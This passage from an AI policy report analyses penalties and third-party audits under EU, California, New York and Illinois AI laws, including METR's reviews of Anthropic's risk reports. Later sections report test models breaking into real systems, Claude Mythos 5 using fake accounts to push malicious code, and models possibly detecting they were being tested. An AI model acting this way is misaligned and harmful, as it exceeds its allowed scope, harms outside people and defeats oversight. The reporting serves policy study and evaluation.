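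A large developer that wrongly concludes the law does not apply will not publish a framework, and that is a violation, even though the mistake itself is not on the list. SB 53's penalty clause does not require intent or negligence, so an honest mistake about coverage could still lead to a penalty, though perhaps a smaller one. The company might also owe a separate penalty for each missing document. If it failed to publish one framework and two model reports and to send four quarterly summaries, it could have seven violations and owe up to $7 million.

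The clause applies only to large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must still publish a basic transparency report, but faces no penalty under this clause if it doesn't.

New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026). The original act allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster. The violations are the same as California's, according to the fuller text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. New York penalises a company that wrongly treats itself as exempt more directly than California does, because that company will not have filed its disclosure statement. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*.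 All these penalties apply from 1 January 2027.

### The maximum penalties compared

The AI Act sets heavier fines for other breaches. Article 99, reproduced on the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII* page, allows fines of up to 7% of turnover for banned practices such as social scoring. Christoph gives the maximum fines under the DSA and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

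| Law and breach | Maximum | For a company with €20 billion of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| EU merger regulation, failing to notify | 10% of turnover | €2 billion |
| AI Act, banned practices | 7% or €35 million | €1.4 billion |
| DSA | 6% | €1.2 billion |
| GDPR | 4% | €800 million |
| AI Act, general-purpose models, including failing to notify | 3% or €15 million | €600 million |
| DMA, failing to notify | 1% | €200 million |
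| AI Act, misleading national authorities | 1% or €7.5 million | €200 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | The same |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | The same |

The EU can fine a company three times as much for hiding a model as for failing to notify under the DMA, but less than a third of what it can fine for hiding a merger. The state penalties don't increase with company size, so they matter least to the richest developers.

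### When hiding a model pays

A developer that cares only about money will compare what it saves by hiding a model with what it expects to lose. Hiding pays if:

**C > p × F**

C is the cost the developer avoids by not notifying, p is the probability that the regulator finds out, and F is the sanction if it does. The sanction deters the developer only if p is greater than C ÷ F.

Suppose a developer has €20 billion of turnover and would spend €15 million on the systemic-risk duties. Its maximum fine is €600 million. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, although they did in the Illumina merger case, so suppose the actual fine would be a tenth of that, or €60 million. The chance of detection must then exceed 15 ÷ 60, or 25%, for the expected fine to exceed the cost of the duties.

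| Sanction | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|
| €600 million (the ceiling) | More than 2.5% |
| €60 million | More than 25% |
| €15 million | More than 100% |
| €1 million | More than 1,500% |

A fine of €1 million would not deter this developer even if the regulator were certain to find out, because failing to notify would save it €15 million.

A fine close to California's maximum may still deter developers there, because the duties cost much less to meet. The largest developers published safety frameworks before SB 53, so complying might cost them only a few hundred thousand dollars more. If the added cost is $200,000, a $1 million penalty deters when the chance of detection is above 20%. The possibility that a court strikes down the law reduces the expected penalty, and Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge.

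In the EU, the formula works least well for small developers. Suppose Larkfield has €100 million of turnover and would spend €3 million on complying with the duties. The maximum fine it faces is €15 million. A €1.5 million fine, a tenth of the maximum, would not deter it even if detection were certain. The maximum fine would deter it if the chance of detection were above 20%. Small developers are also more likely to be near the compute threshold, where outside estimates are least useful. To deter them, the Commission will have to fine them a much larger share of the maximum than it would fine a company like Google.

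### What the formula leaves out

The €15 million includes only the direct cost of compliance. A developer that doesn't notify also keeps its training run secret, which could be worth more. If secrecy were worth another €45 million, the total benefit of not notifying would equal the €60 million fine, so even a developer certain to be caught would break even.

Other factors make hiding a model less attractive. A company that was caught could lose customers and investors, though this would hurt famous companies most, and their largest models are already the hardest to hide. A signatory of the Code of Practice could lose its favourable treatment and face more questions about all its models. If a hidden model caused serious harm, the victims' lawyers could point to the safety evaluations that the developer had a legal duty to carry out.

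The formula also assumes that the developer knows it is breaking the law, but some developers will have miscounted their training compute. A developer that later discovers its mistake may hesitate to file, because filing late would reveal a breach that the Commission might otherwise never find. Article 101 sets no discount for companies that come forward, although the Commission could reduce a fine on grounds of proportionality. It could publish a policy of doing so, as it does for cartels, where the first company to confess can avoid a fine entirely.

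### Penalties that grow with delay

A fixed fine deters less the longer a developer fails to notify. If the duties cost €15 million a year and the fine is €60 million, the chance of detection needed for the expected fine to match the savings rises from 25% after one year to 50% after two and 100% after four. If the fine instead grew by €60 million for each year without notification, a 25% chance would be enough until the fine reached its €600 million ceiling after ten years.

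Article 101 allows the Commission to do this, because duration is one of the factors it must weigh. The article also mentions a "periodic penalty payment", normally a charge for each day a company fails to obey, but sets no rate and does not expressly give the Commission the power to impose such a payment. A published daily rate would make the cost of delay clearer to a developer deciding whether to file.

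The daily rate has to be large enough to matter. At New York's $1,000 a day, a company would owe $15 million after 41 years. US merger law allows more than $50,000 a day, which reaches $15 million in under 300 days. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that US senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. If the maximum applied to a missing notification, a developer would owe $15 million after 60 days.

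Daily penalties could further discourage companies from reporting old mistakes. A company that found an error after two years would face a large accumulated penalty if it admitted the error, and would owe nothing if it stayed silent and no one else found out. A regulator could avoid this by charging the full rate only for days after the company knew, or should have known, that it had to file. That would also fit Article 101's requirement of intent or negligence.

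### Fines and proceedings so far

By early December 2026 the Commission had not fined any provider of a general-purpose model or opened formal proceedings against one. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

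These investigations would concern the agents that broke into other organisations during testing. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the Act's exemption for research. No public report suggests that either company failed to notify the Commission of a model.

If the Commission opens proceedings, a fine is unlikely to follow quickly. Christoph notes that the Commission opened its first cases under the DSA within months of the duties taking effect, but that none of them led to a fine in the first year.

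## Third-party assessment as an alternative or a check

A company can be fined only after someone discovers a breach, and the AI Office has few people to look for one. Legislators can also bring in assessors from outside both the company and the regulator. These assessors could do three jobs, and existing rules cover some of those jobs better than others.

| Job | Question for the assessor | Existing rules |
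|---|---|---|
| Deciding coverage | Does the model cross the legal threshold? | No law gives this decision to a private assessor. In the EU the scientific panel can alert the Commission, which decides |
| Checking the developer's findings | Is the developer right about what its model can do and how dangerous it is? | The EU Code of Practice, for its signatories. Elsewhere, only voluntary reviews |
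| Auditing compliance | Has the developer done what the law and its own safety framework require? | Illinois, from 2028. For online platforms, the DSA |

Outside assessors would help a notification duty most by deciding whether the law covers a developer, but every existing rule brings them in only after the developer has accepted that it is covered. If Larkfield, the invented developer with a model at 1.11 × 10^25 FLOP, had filed nothing, it would not have looked for an external evaluator either. California and New York require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but neither state requires an audit, as the law firm Cooley (2026) notes.

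### External evaluators under the EU Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but lets them do the testing themselves. The Code of Practice asks for more. Its first draft, as The Decoder reported, would have had signatories ensure independent expert testing before release, and named the AI Office as one possible tester. The final safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, leaves the testing to independent external evaluators and allows two exceptions:

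- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has normally been through the Code's own assessment process. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, and the developer must know of no difference in design that would raise the risk.
- The developer has searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and has failed to appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

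The developer judges for itself whether an exception to outside testing applies. The exception for similar models relies heavily on benchmark scores, which can understate a model's abilities if the tester makes little effort to draw them out. A developer that tested a new model lightly might therefore find it similar to the old one and skip the outside testing that could have shown otherwise. The developer must justify the exception in the model report it sends to the AI Office, so officials can at least question the reasoning.

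Evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, skill in testing models, and adequate security and confidentiality arrangements. The developer must give them sufficient access to the model. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), this can include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, the developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their permission.

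"Qualified" and "independent" are loose terms, and the AI Office is working on a scoring system for both. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, experts from 19 organisations discussed a first proposal on 15 July 2026. An independent evaluator should be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Commission is also asking whether evaluators who work inside a company for long periods should rotate, whether they should have a cooling-off period, and whether a regulator should grade them.

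Evaluators under the Code assess risk, not compute, so they do not check the number that triggers notification. They could still help check rebuttals. Larkfield argued in May that its unfinished model would lack high-impact capabilities, and it benefited from forecasting low scores. The Commission could ask such a developer for an outside evaluator's results once training ends, and make acceptance of the rebuttal conditional on them.

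### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require audits of the largest AI developers. Its legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The Act uses the same thresholds as California and New York, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

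The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party every year for an independent audit. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large if that is later. A developer that first passes $500 million in 2028 would become large on 1 January 2029, and the audit duty would apply to it from 1 April.

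Under the audit clause, the developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read these on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

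The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation and its rationale, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The report must also disclose the method, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If officials ask for access, the developer may still redact on the same grounds, so officials may never see the passages it considers most sensitive.

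*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering compliance with the Act's obligations. The enacted wording is narrower and refers to the requirements of "this Section", which contains the duties on safety frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in the next section, so an auditor could apparently certify a company that had failed to report one. A careful auditor might still find the failure, because the framework has to describe how the company identifies and responds to such incidents.

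The audit could also catch some mistakes about coverage, though not when a company wrongly concludes it has no frontier model, because that company will not hire an auditor. If a company that already accepts it is covered estimates that a second model took 9.5 × 10^25 operations to train, the auditor would have to check that estimate against the training records to establish whether the model needed a transparency report.

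A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The penalty alone would do little to deter a company with billions in revenue, but refusing a public audit would attract attention.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE bill had a similar clause requiring an annual independent audit, but legislators dropped it from the final law. The state will therefore have no outside report on whether developers follow their frameworks.

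Illinois auditors will also have to work out what an audit of this kind involves. The Act requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which accountants developed for financial statements, but they will have to assess judgements about catastrophic risk and whether safeguards work. Cooley warns developers that an audit report could guide regulators or become evidence in litigation. That gives developers, who choose their own auditors under the Act, a reason to prefer lenient ones.

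### Licensed verifiers and levels of assurance

Some proposals would have the state vet the auditors. California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general license private bodies to set safety standards and certify AI developers against them. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage that their AI caused.

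Supporters hoped that specialist bodies would update standards faster than a legislature could, and that the legal protection would attract developers without a mandate. But the certifiers would have competed for clients, and a developer could have taken its business to the least demanding one. The main protection against this was the attorney general's power to withdraw a certifier's licence, but using it well would have required knowing which certifiers were too lenient. A bad certificate would also have made it harder for injured people to win their lawsuits.

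DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft from two federal legislators that would have the federal government license "independent verification organizations" and require large developers to hire them as auditors. Virginia has passed a law, SB 384, directing state officials to study whether such a framework is feasible.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, has addressed another problem, the lack of a fixed meaning for "audited". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and others, proposes four assurance levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, in which the auditor still has to accept much of what the company provides. The highest is continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the lowest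 level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

Grading audits by level of assurance would make a notification duty easier to design. A low level would be enough to find an arithmetical error in a compute estimate, but not to detect that a developer had removed a training run from its logs, because the auditor would be working from records the developer had selected. To detect that, the auditor would need to reconcile the logs with cloud invoices or the data centre's own records.

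### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most extensive public example of outside checking comes from METR, a non-profit that has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on catastrophic risk. One of its researchers also found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring. The reviews are voluntary, cover the developer's own findings, and have no legal force.

In October 2026, METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's August report that covers misalignment, meaning the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The *Risk Report* (2026) argues that this risk was low because Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit the harm from the remaining kinds.

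In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low as of July 2026, though this was their best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

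The distinction matters because capabilities are growing quickly. If a model is safe because its capabilities are limited, the same argument may not hold for the next one. Someone who read only Anthropic's conclusion would have learned that the risk was low, but not how soon that could change.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They could not interview staff or inspect the monitoring system for this purpose, so they could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion but not whether Anthropic had described the evidence accurately. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, and readers would then never have learned of it. It could also have redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions. After Anthropic commented, the reviewers clarified some wording and improved part of their methodology. They say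 that none of their conclusions changed, but readers cannot verify this.

METR (2026) had reached a similar result in May. It agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, but found that Anthropic's February report did not establish this. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample and its framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since the report, including METR's own tests.

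The review closest to a dispute about a legal threshold came in November, when METR had much better access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Anthropic had written that threshold, and had updated its threshold for the automation of AI research since the previous report. An outsider with internal data could reopen a question that a developer would otherwise have settled alone. METR could say only "plausible" because the threshold concerned how much AI was speeding up research, which is much harder to measure than training compute.

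Better access also brought more redaction. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. METR listed in general terms what it could not discuss, but readers have to trust its interpretation of the redacted evidence.

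The new access dates from 15 October 2026. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has begun to give a METR team employee-like access, and that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers received company laptops and office space. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish. It can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. But bank examiners have legal powers and work for the regulator, while METR is there because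 Anthropic invited it.

Even preparing for an outside review can expose errors. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed in August, while collecting material to send to METR, that the search had missed some transcripts. These contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

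### Testing by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models that developers give it voluntarily. Its work shows the benefits and possible problems of using a tester with no commercial tie to the developer.

In August 2026 the institute reported on its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model, with its usual cybersecurity safeguards off, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had given it internet access, as was their standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to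 press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

The institute published its findings itself, and in October both it and Anthropic published further investigations. They agreed that Mythos 5 had behaved more aggressively than the other models they tested, but disagreed about why newer models had done better. Developers may have trained those models better, or the models may have detected that they were being tested. If the second explanation is right, the better scores are much less reassuring. A report from Anthropic alone would have shown the public only one side of that disagreement.

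Tests like these do not determine whether a law covers a model, but they could supply evidence for a capability trigger if the Commission adopted one, since the institute can measure a model's performance without knowing its training compute.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR depends on Anthropic's willingness to give it access, and an Illinois auditor will depend on the developer for its fee. The best evidence on how this dependence affects audits comes from factories in India.

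The state of Gujarat required polluting plants to commission an audit of their emissions every year. The plants chose and paid the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's environmental regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left about half under the old system. For the rest they made several changes:

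- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings (back-checks).
- In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how accurate its readings had been.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while back-checks found that 59% did. Many reported readings were just under the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly only under the new one, so the improvement came from their incentives. The plants responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. Gujarat adopted random assignment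 of auditors in 2015.

A small model shows why dependence matters. Suppose an auditor expects to lose future fees R from a client if it reports a breach. If it hides the breach, a back-check exposes it with probability q and costs it L in penalties and lost business. Hiding the breach pays if:

**R > q × L**

If R is $2 million and L is $5 million, the regulator would have to back-check more than 40% of audits to make honest reporting more profitable for the auditor. With random assignment, the auditor no longer loses the client by reporting a breach, so R falls to zero and occasional back-checks are enough.

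The experiment cannot show which of the changes had the largest effect, because the treated plants received them together. It also concerned something easy to measure again, since a second technician can return to the same chimney. A compute total is also easy to check. A second auditor with the same logs should reach nearly the same number, and can ask about any run that the first one left out. A judgement that a model's catastrophic risk is low cannot be re-measured in this way. METR's findings suggest that two competent reviewers could agree on such a conclusion while disagreeing about how well the evidence supports it.

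Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors, but only a few companies train frontier models, and most evaluators who know the field have worked with several of them. A regulator drawing names at random from five qualified bodies might find that three had a conflict of interest.

### Objections to relying on outsiders

Critics of mandatory assessment first cite the shortage of evaluators. The EU's July workshop brought together experts from 19 organisations, and not all of them could examine a frontier model in depth. Access to models does not solve this on its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

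A mandate would create steady demand for assessors, and Illinois has given developers and auditors until 2028 to prepare. METR already raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The shortage of assessors depends on the task. Judging whether a model might deceive its developer takes rare skills, but an accounting firm with a few engineers could check a compute total. The Code's exception for developers that cannot find an evaluator works against growth in the supply of assessors, because it excuses those developers from paying for the capacity that the market lacks.

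Security is a stronger objection, because each outsider with access to a model is another way for information or the model itself to escape. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and that someone had later systematically probed its public infrastructure. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. Outside testing has also caused damage directly. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in test environments that the same outside partner had built and that a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet.

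These incidents are a reason to tighten the conditions on testing. The UK institute no longer gives models internet access by default, and Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on site. Company laptops, like the ones METR's team received, keep data inside the developer's systems. An auditor that checks only compute poses much less risk, because it needs logs and invoices but not access to the model.

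Developers as well as auditors bear the cost of third-party assessment. Anthropic has said that an early collaboration with METR required significant scientific and engineering support from its own staff. Illinois avoids burdening small firms by covering only companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Even a $5 million audit would cost the smallest of these at most 1% of a year's revenue. The same revenue limit would not suit the EU, where a small developer like Larkfield can cross the compute threshold. Such a firm could afford a check of its training logs but not a full audit of its safety practices.

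METR (2026) argues for assessing a whole company at regular intervals instead of checking each model at release. This could spread the cost over many models. It would also cover models in internal use, which a check at release would miss, and make an assessor more likely to find a large unreported training run.

An auditor's dependence on its client is the hardest objection to answer within current law. Illinois bans making an auditor's pay depend on the audit's result, but the developer can still choose another firm the next year. A non-profit with its own funding has less reason to please a developer, though it still needs the developer's permission for access. Legislators could go further by copying the Gujarat reforms. Illinois already lets its emergency management agency charge large developers fees, divided proportionally among them, to cover the cost of running the Act. If the legislature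 extended those fees to audits, the agency could appoint the auditors, pay them from the common pool, and have a second firm repeat part of their work. To catch missing notifications, the scheme would also need to include developers somewhat below the threshold and have the auditor check their compute totals before a decision on whether the law applied.
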